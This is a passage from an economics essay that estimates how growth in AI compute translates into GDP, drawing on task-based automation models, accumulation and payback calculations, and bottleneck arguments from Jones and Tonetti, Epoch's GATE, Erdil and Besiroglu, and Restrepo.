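| AI services | 28 | 164 |
| Electricity | −2 | −12 |
| Human labour | −2 | −11 |
| AI GDP | 42 | 251 |

The total for 2025 is about 0.8 percent of US GDP. Several entries are guesses. For example, Korinek and McKelvey provisionally set labour costs for running AI services at 10 percent of computing costs.

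Official GDP includes most of the $251 billion in consumers' subscriptions, research investment and the sales of firms that use AI. The island accounts combine these amounts. They also include an estimate for free use, because Korinek and McKelvey base their figures on the amount of computing rather than on revenue.

After quality adjustment, AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in each of the two years. At 2023 prices, the island's output in 2025 is $31 trillion, as much as the US economy produces. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure is useful for measuring how fast capacity has grown, but not how much richer AI has made anyone.

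### The earlier dispute about mismeasurement

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. American productivity growth roughly halved after 2004, and some suspected that official figures omitted the value of digital products. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf in 2016, and Chad Syverson in 2017, concluded that the errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown. The errors also didn't match how the slowdown varied between countries. Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion.

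A measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the error grows. If statisticians had always understated growth by half a point, measured growth would be half a point too low both before and after 2004, and the slowdown would be just as large. The missed output would also add up to a large amount. If true growth in output per hour had stayed at 3 percent a year while measured growth fell to 1.5 percent, true output per hour after ten years would be 16 percent higher than the official figure.

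Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually make the errors in national accounts much larger. Better chips and free websites made people more productive or better off, but those gains depended on human time and attention, whereas AI may replace labour itself. They present this as a concern about the future, and it doesn't affect the earlier finding.

### How much of the invisibility is measurement?

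The computing boom's measured effect on GDP is small mostly because its true effect is small. The estimate that one doubling of AI compute adds half a percent to US GDP is based on chip rents and the size of the economy, both in current dollars, so neither a faulty price index nor the lack of a category for AI would change it much. The estimate could be far too low only if AI brought large benefits that chip owners are not paid for.

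Epoch's correction is small relative to total growth but large relative to AI's contribution. Growth accounting attributes about 0.6 percentage points of growth in 2025 to the use of AI chips, and Epoch estimates that official figures omit income from designing them worth about 0.3 points a year. If official figures include all of the 0.6 points, they miss about a third of the combined 0.9 points.

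National accounts probably also miss some growth because they adjust poorly for quality, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. The latest quarterly growth rate in Epoch's report was 1.5 percent, and Epoch's correction would raise it to 1.8 percent. If faulty price indexes had hidden another 0.3 percentage points, growth would have been 2.1 percent, still an ordinary rate for the United States.

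## What is a doubling worth once AI can do a worker's job?

The value of a doubling would depend on how many AI workers there were compared with human ones. If there were one AI worker for every thousand people at work, doubling the number of AI workers would add 0.07 percent to GDP. If there were as many AI workers as people at work, it would add 31 percent.

### AI as extra labour

Suppose that a certain amount of effective compute can do everything one worker does, and call that amount an AI worker-equivalent. A country with H human workers and enough compute for N AI worker-equivalents then produces

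Y = A × K^α × (H + N)^(1−α)

where K is all capital other than AI, such as buildings and vehicles, A is technology, and 1 − α is labour's share of income. Adding N to H assumes that AI and people are interchangeable at every job, including physical ones. If some tasks resisted automation, the gains would be smaller.

One more AI worker adds (1 − α) × Y / (H + N) to output, exactly as much as one more human. Multiplying this by N/Y gives the output elasticity of compute:

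ε = (1 − α) × N / (H + N)

This is labour's share of income multiplied by AI's share of the workforce. It starts near zero, because a few extra AI workers make little difference to a workforce of millions, and rises towards 1 − α.

A full doubling with other capital fixed raises output by a factor of ((H + 2N) / (H + N))^(1−α). Once firms have added enough buildings and tools to restore the usual ratio of capital to output, output is proportional to the workforce, so the factor is (H + 2N) / (H + N). The table uses α = 1/3.

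| AI workers per human worker | Output elasticity of compute | GDP gain from doubling, other capital fixed | GDP gain once other capital has adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 6% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 31% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 54% | 91% |
| Very many | 0.67 | 59% | 100% |

In the last row, doubling the computers doubles the economy once other capital has doubled too, just as Shulman says doubling the people does. Each AI worker is the same in the first row as in the last.

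AI compute's share of US GDP was 0.73 percent in 2025. If we treat that share as an elasticity, today's economy belongs in the table at 0.011 AI workers per human, or about 1.8 million AI workers for an American workforce of roughly 165 million. This figure converts payments for compute into an equivalent number of workers, and does not mean that AI has replaced 1.8 million people.

### Why most of the growth comes late

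Going from one AI worker per thousand humans to one per human takes ten doublings. Physical AI compute in the United States has recently doubled every 7.3 months, and at that pace ten doublings would take a little over six years.

| Year | AI workers per 1,000 humans at the end of the year | Addition to GDP growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 31 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 95 | 4% |
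| 5 | 298 | 12% |
| 6 | 931 | 30% |

The AI workforce triples every year, but for the first two years its effect is smaller than the usual fluctuations in American growth. After seven doublings, which take more than four years, GDP is 8 percent higher than it would have been. After ten doublings, it is 60 percent higher. These figures are somewhat low for the later years because they hold other capital fixed.

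The example counts hardware only. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the ten doublings would take about three years. If algorithms did not improve and the world's chip stock grew at its slower recent pace, they would take about seven.

The table also assumes that AI can do a worker's whole job from the first day. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) model separates two ways more compute helps. Running more copies of a system adds workers to tasks that AI can already do, while training a more capable system lets AI do new tasks. The table shows only the effect of running more copies.

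Large GDP gains could therefore arrive without earlier years of small ones as a warning. Suppose the world's AI chips keep doubling every 8.7 months, and software that makes each H100-equivalent worth one worker arrives only in 2030. By then there would be almost 800 million H100-equivalents, or about one for every ten people. The first doubling after that would add 6 percent or more to world GDP.

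### How many workers is a chip worth?

Shulman's comparison of ten million H100s with eight billion brains gives 0.00125 AI workers per human, close to the top of the first table. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips could thus double the number of researchers while barely enlarging the global workforce.

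Both calculations match chips to brains by counting operations, but today's chips do far less work than that match implies. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of 10.7 million H100-equivalents in the United States comes to 0.065 per worker. If each did the work of one person, doubling them would add 4 percent to GDP, compared with the half a percent calculated from rents. An H100-equivalent rented for about $20,500 in 2025, while American labour income averages around $110,000 per worker. Firms therefore value an extra chip at less than a fifth as much as an extra worker, even though the chip can run around the clock.

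One reason is that the value of an operation depends on the program that uses it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that the best available software determines what a brain's worth of compute can do. A person also learns on the job and remembers what they learned, which a chip can do only if its software allows it.

Memory is another difficulty. Shulman noted that an H100 has roughly the brain's speed but less memory, so a model as large as a brain might have to be spread over a thousand chips. Together they would run it at thousands of times the brain's speed. This arrangement suits a company serving thousands of customers at once better than one that needs a single worker with a long memory.

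The number of operations a brain performs each second is a rough estimate. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess is 10¹⁵, but it could be 10¹⁶, which would cut the number of AI workers to a tenth.

Machines have some advantages over workers. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,800 of them, so a chip that matched a person hour for hour would do the work of nearly five. Developers can also copy their best system as often as they like, and use a much smaller model for easy tasks. Any of these could shift the starting point by several doublings. At present growth rates, a tenfold error in the starting point moves the date of parity by about two years, so the situations in the later rows of the table would still occur, at a somewhat different time.

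### Computers that pay for more computers

So far we have assumed that N grows at a pace taken from recent history. But if AI workers earn enough to pay for more AI workers, their earnings determine how fast N grows. Shulman illustrates this with an H100 chip, which costs about $30,000. A skilled worker on $100 an hour earns that much in 300 hours, so a chip doing the same work around the clock would pay for a second chip in twelve and a half days.

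At today's rent of $20,500 a year, or $2.34 an hour, a $30,000 chip takes almost eighteen months to earn back its price, before electricity costs. The twelve-day figure is shorter only because it assumes that AI can do $100-an-hour work.

Shulman made several corrections to the $30,000 figure. It includes a large markup, because many companies are competing for a limited supply of chips, and a share of the design costs, which would shrink with longer production runs. Both corrections would shorten the payback.

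Rapid expansion would lengthen the time a chip takes to repay its price. The chipmaker TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. It normally recovers the cost of a factory over many years. If the next year's factories had to be so much larger that it needed to recover the full cost from one year's sales, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. If manufacturing is a quarter of a chip's price, as in Epoch AI's example of Nvidia's accounts, the $30,000 chip would then cost about $41,000 and take about 410 hours to repay. Shulman concluded that buyers could easily afford such increases if each chip earned as much as a skilled worker. But memory makers, server builders and TSMC's own suppliers would have to expand just as quickly, and their extra costs would raise the price further.

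Much work is physical, so we need a similar calculation for robots. Shulman put the price of an industrial robot at $50,000 to $100,000 and argued that with good enough software it could replace several factory workers. He expected it to repay its cost in well under a year once mass production had improved the technology. This estimate is more speculative than the one for chips, because neither the software nor mass production on that scale exists yet.

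### From payback to a growth rate

AI workers need buildings, tools and vehicles as human workers do, so an economy can't grow as fast as its chips pay for themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out how fast it could grow. They assume that AI workers already far outnumber people and that technology stands still. The economy saves a fraction s of its output. A part f of the savings buys AI worker-equivalents at a cost of c dollars each, and the rest buys other capital:

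yearly change in N = s × f × Y / c − δ_N × N

yearly change in K = s × (1 − f) × Y − δ_K × K

Here δ_N and δ_K are the fractions of each stock that wear out or become obsolete in a year. Growth is fastest when f equals labour's exponent in the production function, which Erdil and Besiroglu set at 0.7. AI workers then make up 70 percent of the value of all machines and other capital 30 percent. Substituting those proportions into the production function gives the output that each dollar of machines produces in a year:

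q = A × α^α × (1−α)^(1−α) × c^−(1−α)

The growth rate is then

g = s × q − δ

where δ is the average rate of wear, 0.7 × δ_N + 0.3 × δ_K. The economy grows steadily, because every input can now expand along with output.

To find A, Erdil and Besiroglu used the American economy of 2019, which had about $20 trillion of output, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. This makes q about 1,262 × c^−0.7. If an AI worker costs $15,000, q is 1.51, so a dollar of machines produces $1.51 of output a year, compared with 29 cents for a dollar of American capital in 2019. Saving a fifth of output would therefore increase the stock of machines by 30 percent a year before subtracting wear, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for "explosive" growth.

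The main calculation leaves out depreciation. If chips lose 30 percent of their value a year and other capital loses 5 percent, the weighted average is 22.5 percent, and growth falls from 30 percent to about 8 percent. The economy then doubles in nine years instead of a little over two. The table applies the same depreciation rates to other costs.

| Cost of one AI worker-equivalent | Output per dollar of machines, yearly | Growth if the economy saves 20% | Growth if it saves 40% |
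|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $7.55 | 128% | 279% |
| $5,000 | $3.25 | 42% | 107% |
| $15,000 | $1.51 | 8% | 38% |
| $37,500 | $0.79 | below zero | 9% |

A value below zero means the savings would not cover replacements. The AI workforce could not sustain itself at that scale, and growth would still depend on people and new technology. A savings rate of 40 percent is high, but Erdil and Besiroglu point out that some East Asian economies have reached it.

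The $15,000 figure is too low for the growth formula, which uses the cost of acquiring one AI worker rather than the cost per year. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a $30,000 chip that runs for three years at 40 percent of its peak speed and uses another $30,000 of energy. By their estimate of the brain's computing power, that chip does the work of 1.6 people. Dividing the total cost by three years of work gives roughly $15,000 per worker per year. Acquiring one worker costs $18,750 for the chip alone, or $37,500 with all its energy paid in advance. The right figure is probably nearer $18,750, because they allow $10,000 a year for energy and Korinek and McKelvey's estimates imply only about $1,100. At $18,750 and a saving rate of 20 percent, growth after wear would be about 3 percent.

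A robot would cost more than the computing hardware for an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of their calculation, but they put the price at about $100,000 each for tasks such as spot welding. If every AI worker needed a robot, each worker would cost nearly $120,000, and saving 20 percent of output would increase the stock of machines by only 7 percent a year, before subtracting wear.

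At 2023 prices, the accumulation model gives ordinary growth under many reasonable assumptions. The case for rapid growth depends on costs continuing to fall. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about two and a half years for the price of computation. At that rate, $18,750 would fall to about $1,200 in ten years, and better algorithms could bring it that low much sooner. With brain-only AI workers at $1,200, the economy would double in about five months. Trammell and Korinek describe the extreme version, in which improving technology lets each machine build more machines every year, so the growth rate keeps rising.

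### Falling wages

Shulman's payback calculation keeps the wage at $100 an hour, but AI workers would compete with one another as well as with people. In the model, every worker earns

w = (1 − α) × A × (K / (H + N))^α

If other capital stays the same, doubling the workforce lowers the wage by 21 percent, and multiplying it by a thousand lowers it by 90 percent. In the second case, the hourly wage falls from $100 to $10, and the chip takes 3,000 hours to earn back its price, or about four months instead of twelve days.

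The value of a doubling depends heavily on how closely AI substitutes for labour. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) presents a model in which better AI raises wages unless AI and labour are much closer substitutes than standard estimates suggest. If they are perfect substitutes, a chip that does a worker's job can earn no more than the worker, so its earnings fall along with wages.

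However, firms would also add other capital, because cheap labour makes each extra building or vehicle more profitable. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots with immigration. If the immigrants have the same skills as everyone else, wages recover once the capital they need has accumulated.

Recovery is only partial if AI workers cost much less to make than the capital each human worker uses today. Investors keep buying AI workers until a dollar spent on them earns no more than a dollar spent on buildings. In the accumulation model, that happens when the wage equals q × c. If an AI worker costs $15,000, Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply a wage that starts at about $78,000 a year and settles at about $22,600. The time an AI worker takes to earn back its price lengthens from ten weeks to eight months.

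So the objection rules out doublings every few weeks, at least at this cost, but it doesn't stop the process. A further fall in costs wouldn't stop it either. If the price of an AI worker halves, the wage drops by another 19 percent, but the payback time shortens by 38 percent. The growth rates in the table already account for the lower wage. Human workers would also earn $22,600, because humans and machines are interchangeable in this model. Their wages would rise only if general technology improved quickly enough to offset the falling cost of AI workers.

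Land and minerals are harder to multiply than chips or buildings. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which these inputs earn a fixed 5 percent of income. Growth from accumulation alone, which is endless in the simple model, then slows and eventually stops. But every 1 percent of yearly technological progress supports about 20 percent growth in output, compared with about 1.5 percent today.

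### Who would buy the output?

Erdil and Besiroglu raise another difficulty with the idea of copying a town. When the population doubles, the new residents use the second bakery and the second school. AI workers don't eat bread or go to school, so all of their output has to go to the people already there, who would need to want more and better goods rather than just a second set of the same ones.

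Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this, especially if AI doesn't speed up research. They answer that most people live far below the standard of the richest residents of their own country. Raising everyone to that standard would multiply GDP many times without any new technology. This answer is good for the first few doublings but weaker later, because some of what the rich buy, such as a house in the centre of London, is scarce by nature.

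### Factories and power stations

Money saved this year does not become a working chip factory this year. Erdil and Besiroglu model the delay by letting actual investment adjust gradually towards what savers provide. If g is the growth rate without delay and T is the average delay in years, the growth rate becomes

(√(1 + 4gT) − 1) / (2T)

With a three-year delay, growth of 30 percent falls to 19 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu consider such a loss small compared with the other uncertainties, and at that growth rate they are right. But delays slow a faster-growing economy much more. An economy that would otherwise double every month would double every five and a half months. If no factory produced anything until three years after someone paid for it, the economy would double about every eleven months.

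Erdil and Besiroglu use China as evidence of how quickly a country can build. Its economy sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and peaked at 15 percent, so explosive growth would only have to be twice as fast as that peak, with AI helping to build. AI compute has been able to grow much faster than that because it was small and could draw workers, power and materials from the rest of the economy. Once AI makes up much of the economy, its suppliers have to grow as fast as it does.

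Electricity shows how soon this could matter. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1,300 watts including its share of the server and cooling. Running one for every American worker would take around 215 gigawatts, more than 40% of average US electricity generation. Running one for every person in the world would take about three times the world's present generation.

The physical limits on growth are far away. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. The speed of construction is a nearer constraint. According to Shulman, the best solar panels already take less than a year to produce the energy that went into making them, and some thin-film panels in sunny deserts take about eight months. Those figures spread the energy used to build a factory over many years of production, so panels would take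 longer to recover that energy during a rapid expansion. Shulman thinks energy production could eventually double every month. That would require roughly another tenfold improvement in solar technology, whose price has already fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1.

*GATE* includes both kinds of obstacle. It makes compute and other capital more expensive to expand quickly, and it allows for limits on energy and on the heat that computation releases. Users can also set the model so that investors are uncertain how much compute automation will take, which would tend to reduce investment and slow the process.

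A simpler check is to extend recent spending growth. If US spending on AI compute kept rising at its 2025 rate through ten doublings of physical compute, it would reach about $47 trillion a year, more than one and a half times the present American economy. At current price trends, hardware alone can't deliver the six-year example, and nobody could afford the last few doublings, which matter most for GDP.

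Better algorithms need no new factories or power stations. If algorithmic efficiency and physical compute both triple every year, software supplies about half of the ten doublings, and the hardware has to grow about 32-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Yearly spending then reaches about $3.2 trillion, which is around a tenth of US GDP and less than the country already invests each year in everything else.

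## How far do tasks that machines cannot do hold output back?

If machines did nine tenths of an economy's tasks for nothing, output would rise tenfold in a standard model, or a hundredfold if the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. It would rise no further, because people would still have to do the last tenth. The previous section's calculations have no such limit because they assume that AI and people are interchangeable in every job.

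In the task model, total output combines many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. A surplus of one task then makes up poorly for a shortage of another, much as a restaurant that plans its menus instantly still serves no more meals than its cooks can prepare. If all tasks matter equally and Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done, output is

Y = [∫ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

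At σ = 0.5 this becomes Y = 1 / ∫ (1/Y_i) di. Suppose people do one unit of every task, so that output is 1. Machines then make a fraction f of the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks 1/Y_i falls to zero, so the integral falls to 1 − f and output rises to 1/(1−f). If the displaced workers spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each task gets 1/(1−f) times as many people, and output rises by that factor again, to 1/(1−f)². For other values of σ, the exponent is σ/(1−σ) if workers stay put and 1/(1−σ) if they move.

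| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

The figures are multiples of the starting output. They are upper limits because they assume that machines do their tasks at no cost. The shares are based on the cost of tasks rather than their number.

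When workers move to the tasks that machines cannot do, each halving of those tasks multiplies output by the same factor, which is 4 at σ = 0.5 and 2.7 at σ = 0.3. Going from 98 to 99 percent of tasks automated therefore multiplies output by as much as going from zero to 50 percent, and most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks.

### Baumol's cost disease

If machines take over no new tasks, extra computing soon adds very little to output. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and people do the other half, σ is 0.5, and nobody changes jobs. Doubling what the machines produce raises total output by 33 percent. The second doubling adds 20 percent, the third 11 percent and the tenth only 0.1 percent. All ten together do not quite double output, even though the machines start with half of all income rather than the 1 percent in the earlier ten-doubling example.

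The machines' share of income falls from a half to a ninth after three doublings, because their products become so cheap that people spend most of their money on work that only people can do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s using live music. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. Spending moves towards such work, and the whole economy's growth slows towards the pace at which that work improves.

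Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017. In Jones and Tonetti's summary of that model, machines take over tasks at a given rate, while the productivity of people and machines at each task stays constant. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which makes each worker more valuable, and spreads machines more thinly. Bottlenecks may limit growth, but growth can still explode if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Benjamin Jones and X. Liu later let machines improve over time. They found that growth can then stay steady for decades even if automation never pauses, because automation raises capital's share of income while better machines lower it.

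### Seventy years of automation in the United States

Jones and Tonetti used the task model to measure how much automation has contributed to American growth. In their version, firms hand a task to machines when machines become the cheaper way to do it. The two cost the same at that moment, so the switch itself saves nothing. If software costing $40,000 a year replaces a clerk costing $40,000, the firm gains only as the software gets cheaper. If the software's cost falls by 5 percent a year, after ten years the firm is saving about $16,000 a year, whereas the clerk would probably not have become much faster.

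This gives an equation for growth in TFP:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's income share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Both kinds of improvement refer to a given task, and the baseline combines human improvement with all other sources of growth. To separate the terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. No statistics on this exist, so they had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task was automated in each decade. The estimated automated share for private business as a whole rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

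Under their main assumption, σ = 0.3, that rate accounts for 1.7 / (1 − 0.3) = 2.4 points of yearly growth in the effectiveness of labour. Measured growth was 2.3 percent, so the baseline is about −0.1 percent. The 1.2 percent growth in TFP must then have come from machines. Since capital earned 35 percent of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

| Sector | TFP growth, yearly | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Machines' lead over people, points a year | TFP growth lost without new automation |
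|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics, from 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail, from 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software publishing, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last two columns are lower bounds, and the last is the most relevant to the claim about doubling computers. If firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for a new task, the business sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth.

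The choice of 0.3 rests mainly on indirect evidence. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates include firms' ability to reassign tasks from people to machines when wages rise, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. At σ = 0.1, machines' lead in private business falls to 2.2 points a year, and at σ = 0.5 it rises to 6.2. The share of TFP growth lost without new automation is 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5, so TFP would have fallen in the second case.

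The estimated rate of automation matters even more. If the true rate was half the AI tool's estimate, machines' lead shrinks to 0.1 points in private business and becomes negative in software. In January 2026, two months before this version, Jones and Tonetti had put the lead at 5 points or more and called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results. The 3-point minimum is therefore shaky, but the argument that growth depends on giving machines new tasks holds wherever σ is well below 1 and machines improve faster than people.

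### A slow acceleration

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research, so growth speeds up, but slowly. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. In that case, people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. The January version of the paper gave 19 percent.

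They ran the simulation three ways: with machines eventually doing every task, with 3 percent of tasks always left to people, and with the human share shrinking towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first case, while in the second it eventually falls to about 0.5 percent, the rate at which people improve.

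In a second calibration, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti consider even this path slow, given how extreme the assumption is. The American economy has not started on it, since business output grew by only 2.6 percent in 2025.

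How strongly growth feeds on itself depends on a number they call Φ, which is approximately

Φ = (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / output growth

Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. For private business Φ is (0.5 + 1.7 / 0.7) / 3, or roughly 1, and for computers it is about 2. With everything else unchanged, Φ for private business rises to 1.3 if σ is 0.5 and falls to 0.8 if σ is 0.1. Whether growth explodes therefore depends on σ, which economists cannot estimate precisely enough with present data. Knowing that Φ is above 1 would still reveal little about when the explosion happens, because even a Φ of 2 takes about forty years to produce it.

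### GATE's much faster path

Epoch AI's *GATE* also has tasks that complement one another and the same limit on what machines can achieve by doing only some of them. But it ties automation to computing power instead of to the historical record. Let C be the effective compute used to train the most capable AI system, with an adjustment for extra computation when the system runs. Up to a threshold C₀, AI does only a small starting share f₀ of tasks. Above C₁ it can do everything. In between, the share is

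f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

so every tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share. Users choose the two thresholds. Suppose AI starts with 10 percent of tasks and C₁ is 100,000 times C₀, or five tenfold steps. Each step then automates another 18 percent. The compute behind the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, and if algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. AI would take over about 21 percent of all tasks in the first year after the threshold, which is nearly a quarter of those that people still did. Jones and Tonetti's historical rate is 1.7 percent.

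With such a rate, growth is very fast even though tasks are complements. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who reviewed the model in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), report that the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027 in its default run. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) gives default growth of 30 percent a year by 2035. It also quotes Epoch as saying that growth may exceed 20 percent when AI does only 30 percent of tasks, and that growth is 12 percent when AI does 40 percent. Those two figures presumably come from different settings.

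Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth that fast in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Sectors would have to grow by about a quarter on average, and that average includes housing and mines where people dig by hand. They also object that the paper doesn't justify the shape of the automation curve, which matters more than anything else in the model. This is their best criticism, and the calculation above shows why. Their complaint that the starting share of 10 percent is arbitrary is weaker, because Epoch explains that it chose the share to match what the world now spends on computing.

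Another objection is that the model assumes the same elasticity of substitution between every pair of tasks. Benzell doubts that anyone could estimate the elasticity between trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Washing hair and cutting it go together, whereas a podcast is nearly as good without its transcript. Fradkin adds that before software could write transcripts, he would have done without them, so automating that task saved almost no work. Jones and Tonetti's model has the same weakness, which could lead either model to overstate or understate the bottlenecks.

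Epoch acknowledges several of these problems. *GATE* has a fixed list of tasks and does not distinguish between manual and cognitive work. By default, it assumes that workers move instantly to whatever machines cannot do. Epoch describes this assumption as relatively aggressive, and users can switch it off. A single planner makes all investments for society's benefit, including what everyone gains from research, while real companies would invest less. Other omissions make growth too slow, since AI speeds up research only on chips and AI software.

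The planner is the hardest part to reconcile with recent events. According to Cunningham, the model's best level of AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world GDP. American firms were investing about $400 billion a year in computing equipment. The forecast for 2027 assumes that the $25 trillion level of spending had already begun, so it was out of date almost at once. Ege Erdil, one of the model's creators, has said that he does not predict average American growth of 30 percent over ten years, because he expects it to take longer and because the model may be wrong. GATE is better suited to exploring how assumptions interact than to predicting growth in a particular year.

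### When machines can do all the essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where such an economy ends up, without trying to predict when it gets there. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work with enough computation, and that the supply of computation grows without limit. For physical work, he counts energy and the control of machines as part of the computation.

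He then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand or become infinitely valuable for the economy to keep growing. Growing food and producing energy may be examples. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed without its price rising endlessly. His tentative examples include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

Under his premises, machines end up contributing to all bottleneck work, however much computation it takes. Suppose a kindergarten teacher's work takes a million times as much computation as a translator's. At first it makes sense to leave the teaching to people. But as output grows and the number of teachers doesn't, teaching keeps becoming more valuable relative to computation. Twenty doublings multiply the supply of computation by about a million, so even a task that needs this much computation eventually becomes worth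 automating.

Once machines share in every bottleneck, output is

Y = A × (Q + H) + N

Here Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute needed to replace the people who work alongside machines, A is output per unit of compute, and N is what people in the remaining supplementary jobs add. Compute and people no longer raise each other's output, because an hour of work is worth only the computation it saves. Leaving N aside, doubling compute brings the same long-run gains as in the previous section's perfect-substitute model, although Restrepo starts from an economy in which tasks are complements.

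Since H stays fixed while Q grows, labour's share of income tends to zero and output eventually grows as fast as compute. If computers also do scientific work, output grows faster than compute, but it explodes only if the supply of compute also explodes.

Workers' total pay nevertheless ends up no lower than before AI. Restrepo argues that workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must value them at least that highly. This holds only if skill and compute are the only scarce inputs. It fails in the earlier example where wages fell to $22,600, because people there relied on buildings and tools that AI workers also needed.

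The path to automation depends on whether compute or software is the constraint. If software can already do a task but compute is scarce, automation is gradual, and more chips bring it forward. If compute is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, extra chips don't help automate that task, and wages and employment can jump when a new system works. Restrepo expects the real path could mix the two.

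### Which assumptions make the difference

| | Jones and Tonetti | *GATE* | Restrepo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks | σ = 0.3 | One value below 1, chosen by the user | Weak for bottlenecks, loose for the rest |
| What sets the pace of automation | The record since 1950, or that of the computer industry | The size of AI training runs | Left open |
| Tasks people do in the end | None, 3%, or a share shrinking towards zero | None | Supplementary work, and some work shared with machines |
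| Result | 2.5% growth by 2075, or an explosion before 2060 | About 30% growth by 2035 | Growth as fast as compute |

For the next few decades, the pace of automation matters most. When machines are abundant and workers can move, automating a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year adds about x / (1 − σ) to growth. At σ = 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over about 21 percent of those tasks annually, and at σ = 0.5 it still requires 15 percent. The American automation rate has averaged 1.7 percent a year since 1950, and even in the computer industry the rate was only 4.2 percent.

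*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement about AI and growth mostly to economists' belief that bottlenecks are a serious constraint. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical response to Jones and Tonetti, disputes both how far growth will be constrained and when automation will come. Its author expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in the fastest scenario he attributes to them, because he thinks automation will come sooner. Jones says that growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Someone who expects that within ten years can accept his model and still expect very fast growth.

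In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour's share of income in the very long run rises to 100 percent if 3 percent of essential tasks always need people, and falls to zero if machines can do everything. Restrepo's distinction adds a third possibility, in which people keep some jobs permanently without limiting growth. Professional sport, which Jones and Tonetti list among the tasks that may long need people, could be an example. The world can become much richer without more football matches, though not without more electricity, so the number of jobs that AI can't do is a poor measure of how far they hold output back.

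The gain also depends on whether displaced workers can move to other jobs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making a third of the economy free, roughly the share that goes to people who could work remotely at a computer, would raise GDP by less than 20 percent at σ = 0.3 if the former office workers stayed idle. If they all took up the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 percent. If firms also added buildings and equipment in proportion to output, GDP would reach 2.7 times its original level. The gain would start near the low end, since an accountant needs years to become an electrician, and rise as people retrained and firms invested.

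### Faster coding and few extra releases

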